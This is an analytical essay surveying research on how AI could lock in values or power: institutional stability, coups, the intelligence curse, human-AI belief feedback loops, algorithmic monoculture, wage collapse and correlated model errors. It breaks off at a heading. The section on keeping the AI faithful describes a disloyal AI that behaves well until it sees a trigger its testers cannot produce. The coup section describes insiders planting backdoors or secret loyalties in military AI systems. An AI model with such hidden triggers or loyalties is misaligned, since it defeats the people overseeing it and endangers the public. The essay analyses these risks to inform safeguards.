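It is unclear how much each cause matters. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, so immortality alone would achieve little. A ruler who wanted permanence would have to deal with most of these causes at once.

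### Storing values so that they can answer new questions

A computer can protect data from random damage by keeping several copies and following the majority wherever they differ. If each copy of a binary digit has a 1 percent chance of corruption, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03 percent with three copies and about 0.001 percent with five. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which would not hold if a meteor hit a building that housed all the copies. An institution would therefore keep copies in many parts of the world, so that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

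A perfectly preserved text may still not settle new questions. People have copied the Bible for centuries, but nobody can ask its writers about a dilemma created by new technology. An institution could instead preserve a mind that can answer, such as an emulation of a human brain or an AI that has discussed edge cases at length with the founders. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

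### Keeping the AI faithful

Error correction does not prevent learning from changing an AI's values. An AI that runs a state has to take in new facts, and these may alter what it values. People seem to store their values as a messy set of heuristics and intuitions that experience can reshape, and AGI may be similar.

Finnveden and colleagues propose several procedures to answer this objection. For a difficult decision, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original AI, which has had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know. Since the wording of the briefing might affect the decision, the institution would brief several copies differently and have them discuss the case. AIs in long-running jobs need experience and can't be constantly reset, so less experienced copies would check their work and test their loyalty.

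Tests could miss a disloyal AI, however, if it behaved well until it saw something that the testers can't produce but the AI can recognize, such as the factors of a certain enormous number. The proposed remedies are to supervise the AI closely whenever something unprecedented comes up and to read its internal computations. Nobody knows how readable those computations will be in future systems.

An institution that still feared its values would drift could avoid troublesome arguments, forbid philosophy or halt technological progress. Values that could not withstand scrutiny might then survive because nobody was allowed to question them. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that stability could last millions of years on Earth because it would be compatible with complete stagnation. Lasting trillions of years would require space travel and therefore some further progress. They think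 stability for that long is more likely than not to be feasible, leaving aside encounters with aliens, but they would defend only a probability of at least 20 percent as a fairly robust estimate.

This pathway requires AI that is well aligned with *someone*, so it becomes easier as alignment improves, whereas the maximizer scenario results from a failure of alignment. The founders would face a simpler alignment problem than today's developers do, because human-level AI would be enough for them and it could be slow and expensive, since a dominant institution can ban its competitors. If alignment proved impossible, Finnveden and colleagues would expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, so ordinary politics would probably not return.

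### Defending the institution against everyone else

The third claim concerns an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power. Loyal AI systems would do all its essential work, so nobody could bring it down by going on strike. Opponents would instead have to do something actively harmful, and the institution could assign an AI to watch each person.

In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that was probably similar to or greater than a human brain's. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost nearly $88,000 a year, which is far too much for a whole population. The argument depends on computing getting cheaper or society getting much richer. Computing prices have historically fallen by a factor of somewhere between 6 and 300 per decade, and a hundredfold drop would bring the cost below $900 a year.

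Such close surveillance may be unnecessary. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving to settle space. It might even let people vote on its policies. Hacking is the main uncertainty, since a single attack could do global damage in a highly centralized world.

It is harder to explain how one institution would become dominant. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, thinks technology is less likely to end competition between societies than any other source of change, because governments with complete control at home could still attack each other. But he says this competition could still end. The first country to automate research might gain the equivalent of a lead of several centuries within months. The major powers might agree to divide up space, or settlements there might be much easier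 to defend than to attack.

Even if competition continued, the long-run outcome might be predictable. The most aggressive and hardest-working digital beings could outcompete the others and come to populate most of the galaxy. Their values could be as hard to escape as a dictator's, even though nobody would have chosen them.

### Would reflection lead everyone to the same place?

What gets locked in matters less if people who start with different values would agree after enough thought. Finnveden and colleagues concede that this is possible, for instance if there are objective moral truths that any careful thinker would discover. In that case, their claim that a wide variety of values could be stable would hold only for institutions that refuse to pursue philosophy seriously.

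Power itself may discourage that kind of reflection. MacAskill points out that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to justify their views to critics. A dictator can avoid critics, so convergence is a reassuring prospect mainly for a world where open debate continues, and less so for one that a small group already controls.

Some permanence may also be desirable. People might want to protect basic rights permanently, or ensure that nobody ever uses a weapon that could end civilization. Preventing a cruel regime from locking itself in may even require some stable rules. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. But the tools that kept such an institution stable would also work for a regime that blocked voting and moral reflection, so a society that built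 them for good reasons would have to be careful about who later controlled them.

### Rulers who no longer need soldiers

A ruler with obedient AI might not need the soldiers and officials who can refuse to cooperate today. A coup usually requires many people to take part or stand aside, but if AI runs the army, controlling the AI may be enough.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes several ways to get that control. Plotters could use political subversion, or insiders could plant backdoors or hidden instructions in the military's systems. A cyberattack would be especially attractive because the attacker could take over an enemy's forces as well as disable them.

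Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three main sources of danger, none of which requires a power-seeking AI. A head of state could deploy AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally instead of to the law. Someone who helps build the systems could give them loyalties that stay secret until the systems hold real power. Or a few people at a leading AI company could keep exclusive access to the most useful capabilities, such as planning and hacking.

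Automation could also make coups harder. Drago and Laine (2025) note in *The Intelligence Curse* that an AI army needs fewer people to go along with an order, but that its designers can write limits on orders into code instead of relying on social norms. They are unsure which effect will be larger. A system that reliably refuses unlawful orders might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript, provided the plotters can't change the code.

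A successful coup would not show that the new ruler could stay in power forever. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available correction mechanisms would fail. In MacAskill's extreme example, if Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But Finnveden and colleagues observe that human goals are partly selfish, so each copy might put its own happiness first, and such a government might not be very stable. They therefore expect purpose-built AI to be more reliable than copied humans.

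*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states *less* secure in the long run, because the secret police can't frighten an AI agent into confessing and an automated economy creates many redundant and disaffected citizens. The point about AI agents assumes that regimes won't manage to align them, but Finnveden and colleagues think this could be done with enough time and effort. The point about citizens assumes that they can still hurt a regime that no longer needs them.

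### A slower route to a fixed elite

Drago and Laine describe how power could become fixed without a coup. In what they call the *intelligence curse*, states and companies that earn their money from AI lose their incentive to invest in people, much as a rentier state can when it lives on oil revenue. Their argument about permanence depends on another effect, that AI lets people buy results with money much more effectively.

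Wealthy investors today struggle to hire exceptional people because talent is rare and hard to judge, and the best people often care more about their own projects than about pay. A startup can therefore beat a company with far more capital. But anyone with enough computing power could copy an AI that does brilliant research, and a venture capital fund might run hundreds of AI-staffed startups without looking for founders. People who owned substantial capital when AI replaced labor would then keep their advantage, and nobody could work their way up to challenge them. Drago and Laine imagine children explaining their family's high status by saying that an uncle was on OpenAI's technical staff.

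They doubt that politics would correct this. Citing the history book *The Great Leveler*, they argue that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics, and almost never from deliberate political choice.

Drago and Laine also discuss a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two oil-rich autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, that treated their people very differently. Both countries had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers choose policies according to the threats they see to their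 own survival. If they are right, a ruler who doesn't need his people's labor may still look after them because he fears them, but loyal AI police would weaken that reason too.

A coup happens at a particular moment and has culprits, so courts, soldiers and rival politicians know what they are resisting. The intelligence curse is harder to oppose because it can proceed through legal hiring decisions and investments. But it explains permanence less well than a coup does, because a wealthy elite without a loyal army still depends on the state to honor its property rights. Drago and Laine themselves reject the idea that the outcome is inevitable. The intelligence curse looks most dangerous as preparation for a coup, since a population without economic leverage would find it harder to stop one.

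### Why permanence could come early

A society can start to become permanent before it has all the technology for permanence. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the leaders of a world government can very probably hold power for 10 years. If they use that time to secure another 20, use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on, they stay in power indefinitely.

The argument works only if the rulers' risk of losing power keeps falling from one period to the next. Suppose each period is twice as long as the last and the rulers face a 10 percent risk in each one. Their chance of staying in power through ten periods is about 35 percent, and it keeps shrinking after that. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves each period, their chance of never losing power is about 81 percent. The argument therefore depends on whether rulers can learn to prevent threats faster than new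 ones appear.

MacAskill expects AI to give leaders the means and the motive to stay in power. He thinks an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, would probably leave one country or alliance far ahead. Governments would have good reasons to build extensive surveillance, such as preventing attacks with engineered diseases, and could later use it to keep power. Longer lives would give leaders more to gain from holding on to their positions. Finnveden and colleagues add that change might become so fast that leaders would have to make society unusually stable just to live out their natural lifespans.

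Other technologies could prevent change without a police force. Parents might choose their children's values, and a government might design AI citizens who sincerely approve of it. A religious zealot could modify his own mind so that no evidence would shake his faith. In space, a country with a temporary technological lead could claim resources that nobody owns yet. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that the solar system's energy, perhaps a billion times what sunlight supplies to Earth, would let that country outgrow all others without going to war.

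The usual reply is that history has been in constant flux. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, though the ball always settles in one slot. The comparison shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but it gives no reason to think that society has slots to settle into, so the case still depends on the particular mechanisms.

In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over 1 in 3. He also expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. These estimates are one philosopher's judgments, and there is no record of similar cases to check them against. His historical examples, such as the medieval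 crusade that killed about 200,000 Cathars in southern France, are good evidence that rulers will try to make their beliefs permanent, but they don't show whether AI would let them succeed.

### Values written into today's models

AI companies already write down the values they want their models to have. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI maintains its Model Spec. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, reports that company employees write most of this material, with some outside consultation. Stanger (2026) objects in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that a few private firms are setting rules for public life without asking citizens.

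These documents could influence people's values as well as the models' behavior. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o different moral principles. One version favored deontology, which judges actions by moral rules, and the other favored utilitarianism, which judges them by their effects on overall well-being. In the first of two experiments, 124 people responded to 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the versions, and two weeks after that they responded alone again.

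People moved toward the principles of the model they had talked to. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological leaning and 0.98 in utilitarian leaning. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. No group talked to a neutral model or to nobody, but the two groups started out alike, so repeated practice can't easily explain why they moved in different directions. The models had an unusually strong and consistent moral stance, and two weeks is a short time for judging whether the changes are permanent.

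Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, used mathematics and simulations to study longer periods. In their model, each person has an AI assistant that learns the person's values and then pulls the person back toward what it has learned. Meanwhile, conditions change, and different values become better suited to them. For one person and one assistant, the equations are:

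dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

V stands for the person's values, M for the assistant's picture of them and E for the values that fit current conditions. The assistant's influence is α, w is how fast the person learns from experience, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture. If E changes at a steady rate, V ends up trailing it by (α + λ)/(λw) time steps. At the default settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the delay is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant has no influence. Raising λ to 0.5 cuts the delay to 24 steps.

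A constant delay does not make values permanent, because people keep changing. Tomašev and colleagues also assume that some set of values fits the conditions best and that experience pulls people toward it, which may not be how moral change works. Their assistants learn from each user, whereas a company's constitution is the same for everyone. Setting λ to zero in the same equations represents a text that never changes. With the other default settings, people's values then move only a third as fast as conditions do, and the gap grows without end. However, companies can revise their constitutions and people can switch to a competitor's model, so the text would have this effect only if both stopped.

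## Mathematical models of entrenched beliefs, shared errors and falling wages

Tomašev and colleagues model one person with one assistant. As long as the assistant keeps learning, it only delays changes in that person's values. In another model, many people share an adviser that also learns from them, and their beliefs can get stuck permanently. Researchers have also modeled firms that make the same mistakes because they use the same software, and how wages change as AI takes over the last human tasks.

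### When people and an AI adviser count the same evidence twice

Suppose 100 people want to know how well a drug works. Each collects some evidence and asks the same AI, which has learned from what all of them believe. If they treat its answer as independent information, they count their own earlier opinions as new evidence. They become more confident, the AI learns from their new confidence, and the cycle repeats.

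*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models entrenched beliefs using N participants, one of which is the AI. In every round, each participant takes a noisy measurement of the same unknown quantity. Each keeps a private estimate, which is the average of its own measurements, and a combined estimate, which also includes what it has heard from the others. Participants can see each other's combined estimates but not their private ones.

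A *trust matrix*, W, records how much each participant relies on the others. A weight of 0 means ignoring someone, and a weight of 1 means trusting their estimate as much as one's own. The AI gives each person a weight of λ1, each person gives the AI a weight of λ2, and people don't talk to each other. With three people, the matrix looks like this:

| Who is learning | From the AI | From person 1 | From person 2 | From person 3 |
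|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | λ1 | λ1 | λ1 |
| Person 1 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 3 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Confidence then grows from one round to the next according to:

q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W q(t)

Here p is the confidence participants get from their own measurements, and q is the confidence in their combined estimates. Confidence means precision, which is 1 divided by the variance.

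Each time a measurement goes around the loop, the AI counts it with weight λ1 and passes it on to N−1 people, who each count it with weight λ2. This multiplies the measurement's total weight by (N−1)λ1λ2. Qiu and colleagues show that the combined estimates approach the truth if this number is 1 or less and otherwise settle on an error.

With 100 people and one AI, N is 101. If trust is 0.09 in each direction, the number is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81. Each echo of a measurement is weaker than the last, and the original and its echoes together have about 5.3 times the weight the measurement should have. People become overconfident, but in the long run every measurement is exaggerated equally, so the average still approaches the truth. If trust is 0.11 in each direction, the number is 1.21 and the echoes get stronger. After ten trips, the latest echo alone has nearly seven times the weight of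 the original. Early measurements have made more trips than later ones, so chance errors from the first few rounds outweigh all the evidence that comes afterward.

This result holds for the combined estimates. The paper's theorem uses the symbol for the private average, but its proof deals with the combined estimate, and an average of independent measurements always approaches the true value.

A trust threshold of 0.1 sounds low, and with a million users it would fall to 0.001. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust may shrink as a group grows, since a poll of 5 million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. The threshold also depends on whether the AI adds up its users' confidence or averages it. If it averaged, each person would have a weight of 1/(N−1) and the condition would reduce to λ2 > 1, so beliefs would go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than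 they trusted themselves.

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach a more mixed conclusion. In their model, people get evidence only at the start, then repeatedly average their own views with those of their neighbors and an AI. Opinions always converge, but they may end up far from the average of everyone's original evidence. An AI that retrains slowly can bring opinions closer to that average across a wide range of societies. If it retrains too fast, no choice of whose views to train on does this reliably, because the AI keeps training on opinions it has just influenced. Several local AIs, each trained on one community or topic, reliably improve learning, and replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic.

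AI systems might also learn to discount reports that merely repeat earlier ones. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), researchers trained language models to do this, then tested them in a simulated loop. Drift and two related measures of error fell by 65 to 91 percent on average, depending on the model and the measure. The people in that loop were simulated too, but the result suggests that developers could weaken the feedback without asking users to trust AI less.

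### A simulation and a test on real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit debating forum, and one was whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring. In each round, the authority read the group's opinions and gave its own, and the simulated people then updated theirs according to how much they had been told to trust the authority. Another model scored every opinion between 0 and 1.

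On the Ginsburg question, the agents started in two camps that together averaged about 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly all were close to 0.9. Opinions on all four topics ended up near one of the extremes, and the pattern held in eight runs.

The instructions may have contributed to this outcome, since they presented the authority as an expert, required the agents to take an unambiguous stance and forbade them to call the issue complex. The agents also received no new evidence, whereas the threshold in the mathematical model applies when evidence keeps arriving. The simulation therefore shows that such a loop can produce extreme agreement among compliant agents, but it doesn't test the threshold.

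For a test on real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party site over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated, then used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the rest. They arranged these concepts in a tree that branches from general ideas to specific ones. The main analysis used the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

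The researchers measured diversity by finding the smallest branch of the tree that contained both concepts in a random pair. Larger branches mean more diversity, on a scale from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones. If the feedback loop narrows people's ideas, diversity should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward when a model version trained on newer human data replaces an old one.

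The results were mixed. Over the whole period, the diversity of value-related concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo, both by statistically significant amounts. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes the researchers could test. For the last GPT-3.5 Turbo update, however, only two of six measures showed a clear downturn, and one pointed upward. The researchers also followed the heaviest 1 percent of users and controlled for differences such as language and time. All six measures then suggested that updates reduced diversity, but only two of the effects were statistically significant, and the effect on the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

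Dating the effect by version changes also relies on the assumption that other influences change gradually. The method looks for a sudden bend in the trend on the day the site switched versions. But an update changes many things at once, such as the model's style, abilities and refusals, and any of these could affect what people ask, even if the new model had learned nothing from its users. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A narrower range of concepts also doesn't mean that anyone's beliefs are false.

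A randomized experiment would be more convincing. Qiu and colleagues suggest running one with a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for some users, or having AI companies run trials on their own products. To find out which side of the threshold society is on, researchers would need to measure how much an AI's answers change people's beliefs and how much those beliefs then influence the next model. They would also need to know how much of the AI's information comes from sources that its users haven't influenced.

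### Ten firms with one shared fault

Suppose ten firms each make a serious error on 5 percent of days. If their errors are independent, the chance that five or more err on the same day comes from the binomial formula:

P(5 or more) = Σ C(10,k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(10−k), for k = 5 to 10

C(10,k) is the number of ways to choose k firms out of ten. The sum is about 0.000064, or roughly 6 days in 100,000.

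Now suppose all ten firms rely on the same AI model, and a fault in it causes an error at every firm on 4 percent of days. To keep each firm's overall error rate at 5 percent, its error rate on the remaining days, e, must satisfy 0.05 = 0.04 + 0.96e, so e is about 1.04 percent. Five separate errors almost never coincide on those days, so the overall chance of five or more errors in a day is about 4 percent, more than 600 times as high as before.

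| | Independent errors | Shared fault on 4% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each firm | 5% | 5% |
| Average number of errors per day | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Days on which no firm errs | 60% | 86% |
| Days on which five or more firms err | 0.006% | 4% |

Auditing the firms one at a time would reveal no difference between the two systems. The shared system has more trouble-free days, but its damage is concentrated on the few days when firms fail together. Whether people could cope with those days depends on what the firms do and whether they have a backup. Ten retailers mispricing their goods at once would be a nuisance, but ten hospitals misreading scans at once could overwhelm the doctors who normally catch such errors.

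Even a rarer shared fault would matter a lot. If it occurred on only 1 percent of days and each firm's total error rate stayed at 5 percent, five or more firms would still err together on about 1 percent of days, although the correlation between any two firms' errors would be only about 0.19.

The example proves that individual error rates don't determine the risk of joint failure. Estimating that risk requires measuring how often systems fail together on the same cases, which experimenters have begun to do for language models. Comparing pairs of firms isn't enough, because two firms may share an error from a supplier that only they use or from one that serves all ten.

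### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a sudden fault. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can rely on its own recruiter or on an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

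If both firms use the algorithm, the one that chooses last has to take the second name on the list. An excellent candidate whom the algorithm has misjudged will probably go unhired. Two independent recruiters each make more mistakes than the algorithm does, but one may notice someone the other has overlooked.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would make better hires on average if neither used it. The proof requires two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. Second, a firm that chooses last must do better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking.

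The proof starts with an algorithm that is exactly as accurate as a recruiter. If a firm's rival uses the algorithm, the firm does better with its own recruiter, because an independent opinion is more useful. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the firm would do equally well with either, given that its rival uses the algorithm. The firm would do better still if both firms used recruiters, because the rival's recruiter, now less accurate than the algorithm, would leave better candidates behind. If the algorithm then improves slightly more, both firms adopt it, although both would be better off if neither did. The effect is similar to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

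The losses in the paper's examples are small. In one, with three candidates and normally distributed errors, the shared algorithm can reduce the total quality of the hires by about 4 percent. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 with the algorithm and would get 0.552 without it. The conditions also don't always hold. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and in some cases with 15 candidates a firm does better with the same ranking as its competitor. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, every firm should use it.

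*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when any number of firms choose their sources of advice selfishly, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of what the best possible arrangement would achieve. The guarantee assumes that no hire has negative value and that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Without the second assumption, the loss from selfish choices has no limit. A shared prejudice against a group of good candidates could violate that assumption, so the guarantee may not hold in the cases where monoculture is most worrying.

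Raghavan now thinks critics have overstated the dangers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), he and the philosopher Brian Hedden respond to the fear that one algorithm could shut the same people out of every job. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one, however many algorithms there are. The runner-up at one firm may also be the next firm's first choice. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when all decisions come from one system.

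Hedden and Raghavan accept that several algorithms can contain more information than one, but suggest combining them into a single "ensemble" that everyone uses. The ensemble could match or beat a variety of separate algorithms, though they are unsure whether it is practical. It would address the objection about average quality better than it would address the ten-firm example, because it might make errors rarer, but any that remained would still affect every firm at once.

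### Why wages could rise and then collapse

The economic case for gradual disempowerment assumes that AI will make human labor much less valuable. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out when that would happen. They divide all work into small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more and more of these tasks, starting with the easiest. Output depends on three things: Φ, the share of tasks that machines can do; K, the amount of capital, such as computers and robots; and L, the amount of labor. As long as labor is scarce compared with capital, output is:

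Y = A [K^((σ−1)/σ) Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

A stands for general productivity. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Korinek and Suh generally assume that σ is below 1, so the tasks are like the stages of building a house, where extra roofing can't replace missing foundations.

In one of their examples, there is ten times as much capital as labor and σ is 0.2. Setting A to 1, the formula gives these values:

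| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | about 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation raises wages by letting abundant machines take over tasks that scarce workers used to do, which increases output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It also lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks, so that an extra worker adds less. The first effect is larger initially. Once machines can do K/(K+L) of all tasks, or 10 out of 11 in this example, labor is no longer scarce. Some people then have to do work that machines can do, and they earn no more than a machine would cost. Wages fall by about 85 percent from their peak, even though some tasks still need people.

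The table keeps the amount of capital fixed, but in reality people would save and build more machines. The extra capital would make labor scarcer again and push wages up, so wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to saving. With the parameters that Korinek and Suh use for their simulations, capital eventually grows by 18 percent a year. If the set of tasks left for humans shrinks faster than that, wages collapse. If it shrinks by between 9 and 18 percent a year, wages keep growing, but faster automation slows their growth. Below 9 percent, faster automation makes wages grow faster.

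Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

- With business as usual, the human share of tasks shrinks by 1 percent a year, and wages and output both grow by about 2 percent.
- If AI can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete.
- If it takes only five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has built up.

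Wages remain above zero even in a collapse. With the simulations' starting values, they would end up about 64 percent below their initial level and stay there while the economy grew by 18 percent a year.

### What would prevent the collapse

The most important assumption is that there is a limit to how complex human work can be. If there is, machines eventually do everything, and no amount of saving prevents wages from collapsing. If there are always enough tasks that machines can't yet do, wages can rise forever. Korinek and Suh think the brain's finite computing power is a reason to expect a limit, but society could still create a permanent supply of human work by reserving some jobs for people, such as judge and priest.

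A government could slow automation to the rate at which wages grow fastest. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose nearly all the output it could have had. Automating research might help workers with less lost output. If AI speeds up innovation, general productivity rises, and wages rise with it even if workers get a shrinking share of income. Scarce natural resources hold wages down because they limit how much useful capital people can build. When land or minerals account for 10 percent of the economy, wages peak after about ten years even with business as usual.

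Other economists get different results by changing the assumptions about how automation works. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), AI improves by learning from data about the work people do. If tasks are hard to substitute for each other, the economy needs more of the work that machines can't yet do, and doing that work produces data that AI can use to learn it. Wages then stagnate in the long run. If tasks are easy enough to substitute, wages grow without limit. A long tail of human tasks may therefore be less safe from automation than it looks.

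Wages can also be a misleading measure of how workers are doing. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would currently raise average US wages while reducing workers' share of income. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) assumes that a job disappears only when machines can do all of its tasks. If machines can do 90 percent of tasks and a job consists of ten independent ones, the chance that machines can do the whole job is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. As automation continues, fewer jobs survive, and pay in the remaining jobs could keep rising while workers' total earnings collapse.

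None of this shows that people would become poor. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, a single representative household owns all the capital and does all the work, so it gets richer when wages collapse. The model supports the claim that labor could lose most of its value, but it doesn't address who would own the machines, which is the question Davidson and Kulveit disagree about.

To apply the model, economists would need to measure how fast the set of tasks that only people can do is shrinking and compare that with the growth of capital. They would also need to know who owns that capital. They couldn't predict a collapse in wages from current wages and employment alone. In the example with ten times as much capital as labor, the wage nearly triples as the automated share of tasks rises from 50 to 82 percent, then collapses within the next nine percentage points.

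## Experiments on AI errors and on groups of AI agents

In the ten-firm example, one shared fault made joint failures hundreds of times more likely without changing any single firm's error rate. To see how much real AI systems have in common, researchers have compared the mistakes of hundreds of language models. They have also let AI agents set prices and trade with each other. In other experiments, they asked individual models the same question dozens of times to see whether each model's mistakes follow a pattern.

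### Different models, same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards that record how models answer multiple-choice questions, one run by Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both picked the same wrong option. This measure ignores correct answers because two good models agree on many questions simply by being right.

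| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average rate of choosing the same wrong answer | 42% | 60% |
| Rate if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs of models that agreed more often than that | 100% | 97.5% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture made more similar errors. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for these factors. In an extreme case on Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

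Models that agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict haven't necessarily copied each other's faults. Multiple-choice questions include tempting wrong options, and two students who had never met might choose the same one. Some answers may also be marked wrong only because the test is flawed. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, and some of the agreement was due to flaws in the test. For a hospital or a bank, though, the reason may not matter much, because a second model won't catch the first one's mistake if the same tempting answer misleads every model.

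### Why several suppliers may not give independence

Suppose a company has a second model check the first, and an employee steps in whenever the two disagree. When both models get a question wrong, the employee steps in only if their wrong answers differ. If the models chose at random among three wrong options, their answers would differ 67 percent of the time, but on Helm they differ only 40 percent of the time on average.

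Adding more models may not help much either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 models made independent errors and each was right only 75 percent of the time, their majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. The real models fell far short of this because those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

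These studies measure how similar models are but don't fully explain why. Many models learn from much the same public text, and some learn from text that other models wrote. Companies also build products on each other's models. A buyer who wants suppliers whose mistakes are independent would therefore have to compare those mistakes, ideally on the buyer's own kind of work. Leaderboards already hold much of the necessary data, and Kim and colleagues urge leaderboard operators to track correlations between models as well as individual scores.

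Shared errors also distort AI grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A developer who relies on one model to check another could therefore miss the mistakes both models make.

The effects in hiring were more mixed. Kim and colleagues had 20 models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then used the scores in simulated job markets. In one simulation, 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, though some of them may have been unsuitable. If the firms had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 percent.

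In another simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all relied on the same one, as the monoculture theorem would suggest. They did best with the latest model from each AI company. These models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy made up for this. When all firms used the same model, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, because those who received offers had more to choose from.

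### Similar answers when there is no right answer

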